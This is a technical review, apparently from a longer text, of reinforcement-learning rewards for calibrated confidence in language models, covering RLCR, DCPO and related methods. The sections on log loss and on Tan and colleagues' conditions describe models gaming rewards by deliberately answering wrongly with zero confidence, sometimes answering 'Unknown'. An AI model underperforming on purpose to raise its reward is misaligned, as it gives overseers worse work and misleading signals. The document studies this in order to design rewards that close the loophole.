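Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets to test whether the match mattered. They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems and scored the confidence each model gave after its answer. On held-out mathematics, the swap made little difference to the smaller model, whose ECE was 0.024 with swapped targets and 0.028 with matched ones. For the larger model, it raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.087. Matched targets gave both models a lower ECE on all three datasets outside mathematics. On TriviaQA, for example, the larger model's ECE was 0.111 with matched targets and 0.256 with swapped ones.

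On held-out mathematics problems, CALIBER's advantage over methods that give a single confidence was clearer for the smaller model, where its ECE was 0.028 against 0.059 for the best alternative. For the larger model, a method that gave confidence only before answering nearly matched it, with an ECE of 0.023 against CALIBER's 0.022. But that method barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 51% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 80% for CALIBER. The researchers selected each method's checkpoint using these mathematics problems, so the results on other datasets are a fairer test.

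The confidence before reasoning was difficult to train. The reinforcement learning algorithm compares the rewards of attempts at the same question, which all share one success rate. If their early confidences are similar, their calibration rewards are similar too, and the larger differences in the other rewards dominate. The early confidences collapsed to a few values. To prevent this, Finlay and colleagues first trained the early confidence without the rewards for correctness or later confidence, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one.

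## Squared loss as a training reward: RLCR

The derivations so far fixed the answer and let only the confidence change. A model that is learning both to answer and to state its confidence can change either one, so its reward has to favour good answers as well as honest confidence.

Developers usually train reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several responses to a question, an automatic checker grades each one, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. The reward is the correctness Z and doesn't depend on the confidence q. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 whether the model states 51% or 99% confidence, and a wrong answer gets 0 at any confidence.

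*Beyond Binary Rewards* measured the result on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. RLVR on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But after training its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty on every answer and got 37% wrong. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

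### The reward and its theorem

The researchers' alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the squared loss from the correctness reward:

Z − (q − Z)²

A right answer given with confidence q gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q², and a wrong one gets −q². At a confidence of 0.9, the rewards are 0.99 and −0.81. At 0.5, they are 0.75 and −0.25.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

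p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence is therefore p, which gives an expected reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the answer most likely to be correct always has the highest expected reward when confidence is set this way. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. The theorem in *Beyond Binary Rewards* consists of these two results, one about the best confidence and one about the best answer.

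Squared loss alone does not favour correct answers. At q = p its expected value is p(1 − p), which is zero whether an answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect score by writing nonsense with a confidence of 0. Adding the correctness reward changes the expected total to p − p(1 − p) = p², which is higher for answers that are more likely to be correct.

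RLCR weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Under RLVR, raising p by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the expected reward. Under RLCR, it adds only 0.03 when p rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but 0.17 when p rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

### Why log loss can reward a deliberate mistake

Log loss also elicits p, so it might seem an equally good choice for the calibration term. To see the difference, take a reward λZ − S(q, Z), where S is any smooth proper loss and λ is the weight on correctness. With honest confidence, the expected reward changes with p at the rate

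λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

Better answers earn more as long as this rate is positive. For squared loss, the bracket is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For log loss, the bracket is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite λ can exceed it for every p.

Suppose λ = 1 and the model's best answer has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct. If the model gives that answer with a confidence of 0.3, its expected reward under log loss is 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 = −0.31. If it instead gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0, its reward is 0. A deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever p is below about 0.65. Raising λ to 5 lowers that threshold to about 0.018, which may be harmless in practice, but sufficiently hard questions will always fall below it.

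### Substituting the absolute loss

With absolute loss in place of squared loss, the reward becomes Z − |q − Z|. A right answer earns q and a wrong one earns −q, so the expected reward is

pq − (1 − p)q = q(2p − 1)

As with absolute loss on its own, the best confidence is 1 when p is above 1/2 and 0 when p is below it.

| Probability of correctness (p) | RLCR: best confidence | RLCR: expected reward | Absolute loss: best confidence | Absolute loss: expected reward |
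|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.80 |

The substitution therefore harms accuracy as well as confidence. When p is below 1/2, right and wrong answers both receive a reward of 0 once the confidence has fallen to 0. A model that improves from a 10% to a 40% chance of success then gets no extra reward, even though these questions have the most room for improvement. RLCR also gives every answer a reward of 0 at a confidence of 0, but it moves the confidence to 0 only if the answer has no chance of being right.

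A smaller weight on the absolute loss would restore the incentive to answer well, but the best confidence would still be 0 or 1. With the reward Z − ½|q − Z|, an answer given with a confidence of 0 earns p/2 on average, so better answers earn more.

### What RLCR achieved

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on two datasets. The first had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from which they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, to vary the model's uncertainty. The second had 15,000 Big-Math problems, all with numerical answers, which software can grade almost without error. In each response, the model reasoned, answered, discussed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence.

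The RLCR paper compares RLCR with an approach that uses more compute, in which a second Qwen2.5-7B learns to predict whether the RLVR model's responses are correct. One version of this classifier was trained with log loss and another with squared loss. The table gives the ECE of each method. "Other datasets" are those outside the training domain.

| Method | HotpotQA | Other datasets | Mathematics | Other datasets |
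|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| RLVR with log-loss classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| RLVR with squared-loss classifier | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

RLCR was only slightly less accurate than RLVR, scoring 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA and 72.7% against 72.9% on mathematics. The classifiers trained with squared loss and log loss had similar errors within the training domain, as expected from two proper losses with the same optimum. Outside that domain, each did better than the other once, so these results give no reason to prefer squared loss to log loss for a classifier.

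Much of RLCR's gain on HotpotQA came from correcting the overall level of confidence. Its Brier score was 0.21, down from 0.37 under RLVR. A model that stated 62% on every question, its average accuracy, would have scored about 0.24. On mathematics, a right answer from RLCR had higher confidence than a wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 78% for both classifiers. (This percentage is the AUROC, usually written as a number from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect ranking.)

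The reward mattered more than the written discussion of uncertainty. Asking the RLVR model to write the same kind of discussion lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the discussion.

Outside the training domain, an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large. The theorem gives the best confidence for each question, but training only corrects the model on questions it has seen. The RLCR model's confidences in conflicting answers to the same question also added up to more than 1. One variant first learned to discuss uncertainty from examples written with DeepSeek-R1. After mathematics training, its ECE on the other datasets was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for standard RLCR, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9%.

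### Which rewards a model cannot game

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend the theorem to any reward that pays f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where f and g are smooth. They ask when a model can raise its reward by answering wrongly on purpose, so that a low confidence becomes accurate. A reward favours both honest confidence and best effort exactly when

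- f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q for every q between 0 and 1
- this common value is never positive
- f(0) ≥ g(0)

The equality gives the expected reward, pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q), zero slope in q at q = p. The sign condition makes that point a maximum, and if the common value is always negative, p is the only best confidence. The condition at zero ensures that, with honest confidence, a higher probability of being correct never lowers the expected reward. The expected reward then changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. This gap never shrinks as confidence rises, so if it is nonnegative at 0, it is nonnegative everywhere.

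For RLCR, the common value is −2 and the gap is 2q. Absolute loss does not satisfy the equality, because f′ = 1 and g′ = −1 make the two sides −1/(1 − q) and −1/q, which are equal only at q = 1/2. RLVR satisfies all the conditions, but its common value is 0, so no confidence earns more reward than another.

The conditions also limit how heavily a developer can weight calibration. If the reward is Z − k(q − Z)², then f(0) = 1 − k and g(0) = 0, so k can be at most 1, which is the value RLCR uses. With k = 2, the expected reward for honest confidence is p(2p − 1), which is negative below p = 1/2. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would then earn −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0.

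These rewards, like the proper losses earlier, can be read as averages over decision thresholds. For RLCR, each threshold t from 0 to 1 has a quiz in which a right answer scores 2(1 − t), a wrong one scores −2t and abstaining scores 0. Answering has a positive expected score if p is above t. A model that states a confidence of q answers the quizzes with thresholds below q. Its average score over all the quizzes is the RLCR reward, which is 2q − q² if the model is right and −q² if it is wrong.

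Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit the loopholes in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on mathematics problems and on HotpotQA, including a version of HotpotQA with two sources removed at random. The model's accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

| Reward | HotpotQA with sources removed: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath-103K: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
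| Correctness only (RLVR) | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 |
| Squared loss with k = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Squared loss only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With k = 2, accuracy on the altered HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. This fits the prediction that giving up earns more reward when success is unlikely. By the end of training, models that gamed the reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

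However, models do not always exploit a loophole. On hard Big-Math problems, where most attempts fail, accuracy with k = 2 was still 31.9%, close to the 32.3% with the correctness reward. Tan and colleagues do not establish when training leads a model to exploit the loophole. They also show that a developer can keep log loss by restricting confidence to between 1/203 and 202/203, which bounds the loss, and weighting the loss by about 0.19. With these settings, accuracy stayed close to RLVR's.

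The conditions also do not guarantee good training. One reward that meets all of them gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence. Training with this reward reduced accuracy on the easy DeepMath-103K problems to 33.1%.

### Learning only from sampled confidences

The best confidence under RLCR is p, but the model has to find it by trial. It writes a number, receives a reward for that number, and learns nothing directly about the numbers it did not write. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, show how this slows learning. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the value qᵢ, uᵢ the expected calibration reward for that value, and ū the average of these rewards over all the values it might state. The gradient on the model's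 score for qᵢ, which determines πᵢ, is

πᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

A confidence value that the model rarely states therefore gets only a small gradient, however good the value is. Suppose an answer has p = 0.3, and the model states 0.95 with probability 98% and 0.3 with probability 2%. The gradient towards 0.3 is 0.008, compared with 0.106 if the two values were equally likely. If the model samples 32 responses to the question, there is also a 52% chance that it never states 0.3.

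Before training, the three models that Wang and colleagues examined gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to a set of mathematics problems, and their confidence was high on wrong answers too. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its ECE, but its confidences remained concentrated on a few values. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

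It is less clear how far this prevents the model from telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers report that AUROC did not improve during RLCR training. Yet in their final results on eight mathematics benchmarks, AUROC averaged 0.82 for the RLCR model and 0.72 for the untrained one.

Their remedy is to spread out the confidences before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a target confidence halfway between its correctness and the question's success rate. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of responses for each target value. Starting RLCR from this model lowered average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on the mathematics benchmarks and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight other benchmarks, while accuracy rose slightly on both sets. The reward was unchanged, so the gain must have come from the starting model.

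Another approach is to calculate the gradient instead of estimating it from samples. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the identity behind the corrected reward described earlier for a model that chooses among options. If the model gives option a probability πₐ, and cₐ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, the reward cₐ − πₐ has the average gradient

Σ πₐ(cₐ − πₐ)∇log πₐ = Σ (cₐ − πₐ)∇πₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (πₐ − cₐ)²

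The first step holds because π∇log π = ∇π. Sampling is therefore necessary only when the developer can observe just the outcome of the option the model chose. For example, an office might learn whether it sent a letter to the right department, but not which department would have been right.

*ConfTuner* calculates the gradient directly for stated confidence. After the model has answered, the method reads the probability πᵢ of each confidence token from 0 to 100 and minimises the tokenised Brier score:

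Σ πᵢ(Z − i/100)²

Every possible confidence now contributes to each update. On HotpotQA, this lowered ECE from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gain may be smaller for Qwen because the gradient for each token still contains the factor πᵢ. Although the method removes sampling noise, the probability of an initially rare value still changes slowly.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) stop using written confidence numbers in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. They point out that a sampled confidence with mean q̄ and variance v has an expected squared loss of (q̄ − T)² + v for any target T, so random variation in the number adds to the loss. A model can avoid this extra loss by always stating the same number for a given response, but the trained models used the same few numbers for right and wrong answers alike. With RLCR on mathematics, a user who wanted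 to accept only answers above some confidence had just 15 thresholds to choose from.

Their method, CREDO, reserves one token for high confidence and one for low, and takes the relative probability of the high token as q. Because q varies continuously, squared loss can train it directly, while reinforcement learning still trains the answer. The gradient contains the factor q(1 − q), so learning can still be slow when q starts near 0 or 1.

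In tests on Qwen3-8B, CREDO provided 372 thresholds on mathematics. Its ECE there was 0.094 in one training run, while RLCR averaged 0.159 over three. Fan and colleagues also tried changing only how the RLCR model's confidence is read, by averaging its possible values instead of sampling one. This raised AUROC from 0.831 to 0.852 but did not improve ECE, which was 0.163. CREDO also gives more weight in training to answers whose correctness differs most from the stated confidence. Without that weighting, its ECE on mathematics was 0.122, so the new way of reading and training the confidence accounts for only part of its lead over RLCR.

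## Absolute loss as a training reward: DCPO

Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) gives a model separate rewards for its answer and its confidence, and bases the confidence reward on absolute loss. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) proposed it in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* because, in their tests, RLCR and a similar method improved calibration but left the model less accurate than RLVR alone did.

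They attribute this to a conflict between improving accuracy and correcting overconfidence. An overconfident model is usually still somewhat more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so training that makes right answers more common raises its average confidence. Correcting overconfidence means lowering that average.

The proof of this conflict treats accuracy as fixed in calculating how to reduce the calibration error. Suppose a model is right half the time, with a confidence of 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.85, 35 percentage points above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 60% and changes nothing else, average confidence rises to 0.86 but the gap falls to 26 points. Better answers can thus reduce overconfidence, so the case for DCPO rests more on its results than on this proof.

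### Separate rewards for answer and confidence

DCPO builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

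For each question, DCPO works as follows.

1. The model writes eight responses. Each has a block of reasoning that ends in an answer, then a marker, then a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. A checker marks the answers. This gives each response its correctness Z and the group its accuracy G, the share of the eight answers that are right.
3. The reasoning block earns a reward of Z. The confidence earns −|q − T|, where T = λG + (1 − λ)Z.
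4. The algorithm calculates one set of advantages from the correctness rewards and another from the confidence rewards.
5. It applies the correctness advantages only to the tokens of the reasoning block, and the confidence advantages only to the tokens of the confidence. Ma and colleagues call this masking the gradient.

The weight λ is 0.5 in the main experiments, so the target is halfway between the group's accuracy and the answer's own correctness. If six of the eight answers are right, the group's accuracy G is 0.75, and the target is 0.875 for each right answer and 0.375 for each wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 then gets a reward of −0.025 on a right answer and −0.525 on a wrong one. Responses that break the required format get a penalty of 1, and their share fell from 1.6% to 0.15% during training.

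The separation removes one danger of absolute loss. When we substituted absolute loss into RLCR's combined reward, a model with less than a 50% chance of being right had no incentive to improve its answer. DCPO rewards the reasoning block only for correctness, so a model gains nothing by answering badly and stating a low confidence. But both sets of advantages still update the same parameters, so learning one task can affect the other.

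### What the reward teaches

Let p be the model's success rate on the question, and let s be the chance that this answer is right, given the reasoning that led to it. If the group is large, G is close to p. The target is then λp + (1 − λ) with probability s and λp with probability 1 − s.

Squared loss is lowest at the mean of these targets:

λp + (1 − λ)s

Absolute loss is lowest at their median, which is

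- λp + (1 − λ) if s is above 1/2
- λp if s is below 1/2

The expected absolute loss is a straight line in q between the two possible targets, with slope 1 − 2s, as it was for a single label. Mixing in the group's accuracy only moves the ends of that line inward from 0 and 1. The best confidences with λ = 0.5 are as follows.

| Success rate on the question (p) | Chance this answer is right (s) | Best confidence, squared loss | Best confidence, absolute loss |
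|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

When the reasoning reveals nothing about whether the answer is right, s equals p. Squared loss then gives the correct confidence, while absolute loss gives 0.85 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.15 for one with a 30% chance.

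When the reasoning is informative, neither loss trains the confidence to equal s, because half of the target depends on the other attempts, which pulls the confidence towards p. Absolute loss also pushes it towards 0 or 1, so for an answer with s = 0.9 on a question with p = 0.5, its result is slightly closer to 0.9 than that of squared loss. Squared loss on the answer's own label alone would give exactly 0.9.

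The two best confidences differ by (1 − λ)(1 − s) when s is above 1/2 and by (1 − λ)s when it is below. With λ = 0.5, the difference is less than 0.25 for any s other than 1/2, and it shrinks to zero as s approaches 0 or 1.

These values change a little in a group of eight, where G varies by chance and includes the answer itself. For p = s = 0.7, the median target is 0.81 instead of 0.85, while the mean is still 0.70.

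### A theorem about a different loss

Ma and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper loss, the best confidence averaged over a model's answers to a question equals the model's success rate on that question. The theorem does not apply to DCPO's own reward, which is not strictly proper, and its conclusion is also false for that reward. For p = s = 0.7 and a large group, the average is 0.85.

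The proof relies on the assumption that if a loss is lowest when the confidence equals the outcome, then the expected loss is lowest when the confidence equals the probability. Absolute loss has the first property but not the second.

Squared loss would satisfy the theorem's conclusion even with DCPO's mixed target. The chance s averages to p over the model's answers, so the target λp + (1 − λ)s also averages to p. Matching the average is weaker than calibration, though. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives 0.85 to every right answer and 0.35 to every wrong one has an average confidence of 0.70, but it is miscalibrated because its accuracy is 100% on the answers given 0.85 and 0% on those given 0.35.

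Tan and colleagues also object that DCPO's reward is not proper, so it does not necessarily encourage a model to be calibrated. Their objection is theoretical, since they did not include DCPO among the rewards they tested.

### Does absolute loss make training less noisy?

Ma and colleagues also argue that using group accuracy as the target reduces the variance of the gradient. With a single label, the derivative of |q − Z| with respect to q is −1 for a right answer and +1 for a wrong one. Its mean is 1 − 2p and its variance is

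1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p)

(The main text prints this as 4p(p − 1), which would be negative, but the appendix has the right sign.) The paper then replaces Z with the group's accuracy and assumes that this accuracy equals p exactly. Under that assumption, the derivative is constant, so its variance is zero.

This argument supports averaging over a group, but it does not favour absolute loss over squared loss. The derivative of the squared loss, 2(q − Z), also has variance 4p(1 − p). The accuracy of a real group is also not exactly p. For p = s = 0.7, groups of eight and a confidence of 0.7, the variances are as follows.

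| Target | Variance of derivative, squared loss | Variance of derivative, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| Own correctness (Z) | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Group accuracy (G) | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| DCPO's mixture (λ = 0.5) | 0.29 | 0.87 |

Under squared loss, averaging over eight attempts divides the derivative's variance by eight, whatever the confidence. Under absolute loss, the derivative depends only on whether the target is above or below the confidence. When the confidence is close to the success rate, the group's accuracy is about equally likely to fall above or below the confidence, so the derivative's sign is nearly random. Averaging reduces the variance under absolute loss when the confidence is far from the success rate. At a confidence of 0.95, for example, using group accuracy as the target lowers the variance from 0.84 to 0.22.

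DCPO trains with the policy gradient instead of this derivative, because the model writes its confidence as text and, as Fan and colleagues note of RLVR, the checker's verdict is not differentiable in the model's parameters. The policy gradient multiplies the advantage of each sampled confidence by the gradient of its log-probability. The noise in this product depends on which confidences the model samples and how their rewards compare within the group.

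At this stage, the choice of loss may make no difference. For example, if all eight responses state a confidence of 0.9 and six are right, the rewards for right and wrong answers are −0.025 and −0.525 under absolute loss, and about −0.001 and −0.276 under squared loss. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both pairs become 0.58 and −1.73. The two losses produce different updates only when the responses in a group state different confidences.

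Ma and colleagues also tracked the size of the policy gradient during training. It fluctuated sharply under RLCR and under DCPO with λ = 0, but was steadier under standard DCPO. The first two methods use different losses but the same target, the answer's own correctness, so the steadier training probably came from adding the group's accuracy to the target.

### Results on mathematics

In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode switched off, on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. They tested the model on MATH-500 and on four sets of competition problems, two from the AIME and two from the AMC. The table gives averages over the five test sets.

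| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarded for correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO (λ = 0.5) | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, λ = 0 | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO, λ = 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| DCPO, λ = 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| DCPO, λ = 1 | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO without separate optimization | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's advantage over RLCR was clearer in accuracy than in ECE. The 0.011 difference in ECE is small, given that two of the five test sets contain only 30 problems each. DCPO was much better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.91 on AIME 2024 and 0.95 on AIME 2025, compared with 0.82 and 0.62 for RLCR.

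RLCR was less accurate than GRPO, but the size of the gap depends on whether the GRPO model also had to state its confidence. The GRPO model scored 60.4% when the researchers did not ask for a confidence and 57.4% when they did. RLCR scored 3.9 points below the first figure and 0.9 below the second. DCPO matched the 60.4% while also stating its confidence.

The results were similar on three sets of programming problems, where average accuracy was 51.5% for DCPO and 51.4% for GRPO. Average ECE was 0.175 for DCPO, 0.186 for RLCR and 0.287 for GRPO. With the larger Qwen3-14B, DCPO was more accurate than RLCR on all five mathematics sets but had a slightly higher ECE on two of them.

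The version with λ = 0 is the most direct test of absolute loss, since its target is a single label and its best confidence is always 0 or 1. Yet its ECE of 0.138 was almost the same as RLCR's. A model that states only 0 or 1 has an ECE equal to the share of answers it misjudges, so its ECE would be 0.138 if it misjudged about one answer in seven. If a model can usually tell from its own reasoning whether a solution worked, it can state only 0 or 1 and still have a low ECE.

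At the other extreme, λ = 1 should suit absolute loss well, because the median of a group's accuracy is always close to p. But it had the highest ECE of any λ. Its ECE was only 0.038 on MATH-500, but 0.330 on AIME 2024 and 0.433 on AIME 2025, nearly all of it from overconfidence. This may have happened because the model could not tell hard questions from easier ones. If it solved most of the training questions that looked alike to it, absolute loss would reward reporting their median success rate, which would be above the mean. Squared loss might also have transferred poorly to problems this hard, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

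### An independent comparison

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B with both methods on the same training problems and tested it on the same five sets. DCPO was again more accurate, at 58.8% against 53.9% for RLCR, but this time it had the higher ECE, 0.139 against 0.105. RLCR also had the higher AUROC, 0.857 against 0.831. DCPO did not fully preserve accuracy here, since a model trained with GRPO alone reached 63.8%.

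Both methods were poorly calibrated outside mathematics. On five sets of factual questions, DCPO's average confidence was 0.78 but its accuracy was 0.32, and its ECE was 0.483. RLCR's ECE was 0.354.

On AIME 2025, the model trained with DCPO was right 31% of the time, but its average confidence was 0.49. The loss alone does not explain this overconfidence, because DCPO's reward favours a confidence that is too low when a model has less than an even chance of being right and its reasoning gives no further sign of whether the answer is correct. The model more likely carried over confidences that suited the easier training problems.

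The two studies also disagree about the spread of DCPO's confidences. Ma and colleagues found them well spread between 0 and 1, but Ni and colleagues found them concentrated at the high end on one AMC test. Both studies found that RLCR's confidences clustered towards the extremes. On the same AMC test, Ni and colleagues found over 99% of RLCR's confidences in the lowest or highest band.

RLCR, which uses squared loss, was the polarised method, even though absolute loss is the one that favours 0 and 1 for a single label. DCPO's target accounts for the difference. With eight attempts and λ = 0.5, the target can take 16 values, from 0 to 0.4375 for wrong answers and from 0.5625 to 1 for right ones. A model that learns to predict these targets will spread out its confidences under either loss. RLCR's target is always 0 or 1, and its confidences can cluster at those values because the model is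 nearly certain of the outcome or because it rarely samples anything in between.

### How an improper reward can score well

The harm from absolute loss depends on how uncertain the answers are. As noted earlier, on most MATH-500 problems Qwen3-8B either succeeds nearly every time or fails nearly every time. For these problems, p and s are both near 0 or 1, so the two losses lead to almost the same confidence. The finished reasoning can make it even clearer whether an answer is correct. We expect absolute loss to do more harm on questions that stay uncertain after the model has answered, such as forecasts of news events.

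DCPO also differs from RLCR in three ways at once: its loss, its target and its separate advantages. Evidence from other methods suggests that the target and separate advantages can help without absolute loss. Finlay and colleagues built DCPO-lite, a simplified method, for their experiments on confidence before and after reasoning. It keeps DCPO's target but uses squared loss and a single combined reward. The table compares each variant's ECE with RLCR's in the same study.

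| Method | Loss | Target | Separate advantages | ECE | RLCR's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCPO | Absolute | Mixed | Yes | 0.128 | 0.139 |
| DCPO, λ = 0 | Absolute | Own correctness | Yes | 0.138 | 0.139 |
| DCPO without separate optimization | Absolute | Mixed | No | 0.258 | 0.139 |
| DCPO-lite, 7 billion parameters | Squared | Mixed | No | 0.059 | 0.092 |
| DCPO-lite, 30 billion parameters | Squared | Mixed | No | 0.027 | 0.029 |

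DCPO-lite also had a lower ECE than RLCR on all three datasets outside mathematics, for both model sizes. Since both methods use squared loss and a combined reward, the mixed target most likely explains the gain. This target makes the optimal confidence slightly wrong whenever s differs from p, but it also reduces noise in the feedback, which may matter more in a short training run.

With a combined reward, the mixed target did better than RLCR under squared loss but much worse under absolute loss. This is the closest thing to a published comparison of the two losses, but it is only suggestive because the models and training data differed.

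Separation also works with squared loss. Ni and colleagues' own method, CoCal, trains a probe with separate parameters, so the training cannot affect the model's answers. The probe is trained with squared loss to predict whether each answer is correct. On mathematics, it had an ECE of 0.096, lower than RLCR or DCPO, while accuracy stayed at GRPO's 63.8%. When the researchers applied the probe to models trained with DCPO, it had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the models' stated confidence at all three stages of training they examined. Those models' activations therefore held information about correctness that DCPO had not taught them to express. However, CoCal uses direct supervision instead of reinforcement learning, so its advantage over DCPO cannot be attributed to squared loss alone.

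A researcher could isolate the effect of the loss by keeping DCPO's target and separate advantages and replacing |q − T| with (q − T)². Ma and colleagues report no such run. Their appendix describes calibrating a model with squared loss, but only after GRPO training had finished, for 80 further steps with no reward for correctness. In their ablations, calibration outside the main training run gave an accuracy of 56.3% and an ECE of 0.223. Even if that run used squared loss, it would be weak evidence about the choice of loss, because squared loss alone does not reward right answers.

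## Wrong correctness labels: what each loss learns

So far, we have assumed that the checker marks every answer correctly, but text-matching rules and language-model judges make mistakes. Suppose the checker passes a wrong answer with probability α, the false-pass rate, and fails a correct one with probability β, the false-fail rate. The model trains on the checker's mark Y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, instead of the true correctness Z.

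### Squared loss learns the pass rate

An answer with probability p of being correct can pass in two ways. It can be correct and the checker recognises it, which has probability p(1 − β), or it can be wrong and the checker misses the error, which has probability (1 − p)α. The total probability of a pass is

r = α + (1 − α − β)p

The expected squared loss against the mark is (q − r)² + r(1 − r), which is lowest when the confidence q equals r instead of p. If the checker flips 20% of labels in each direction, r = 0.2 + 0.6p. An answer with a 90% chance of being correct then gets a confidence of 0.74, and one with a 10% chance gets 0.26.

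Confidence is too high when p is below α/(α + β) and too low when p is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same relation for average accuracy. For example, a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of correct ones overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is higher.

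If α and β are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, r rises with p. Squared loss then still gives higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct, although the confidence values themselves are wrong.

Wrong labels do less damage to learning the answers than to learning the confidences. In GRPO, subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the false-pass rate α, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, so the training signal keeps its direction and is only multiplied by 1 − α − β. But α remains in the confidence target. A developer could therefore see accuracy improve normally while the confidences settle at the wrong level.

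### Why absolute loss keeps the verdict

Now suppose the checker flips every label with the same probability η, so α = β = η. With probability 1 − η the model receives the absolute loss for the true label, and with probability η the loss for the opposite label. These two losses are q and 1 − q in some order, so they always add up to 1. If L is the absolute loss against the true label, the average loss over the flips is

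(1 − η)L + η(1 − L) = η + (1 − 2η)L

When η is below 1/2, the expected loss on noisy labels increases with L, so the confidence that minimises the expected loss on clean labels also minimises it on noisy ones. The best confidence is still 1 for answers that are more likely right than wrong and 0 for the others.

Under squared loss, the loss when an answer is labeled correct and the loss when it is labeled incorrect add up to q² + (1 − q)², which is 1/2 at q = 0.5 and 1 at q = 0 or 1. Flipped labels therefore add a penalty that grows as q moves away from 0.5, which lowers the learned confidence from 0.9 to 0.74.

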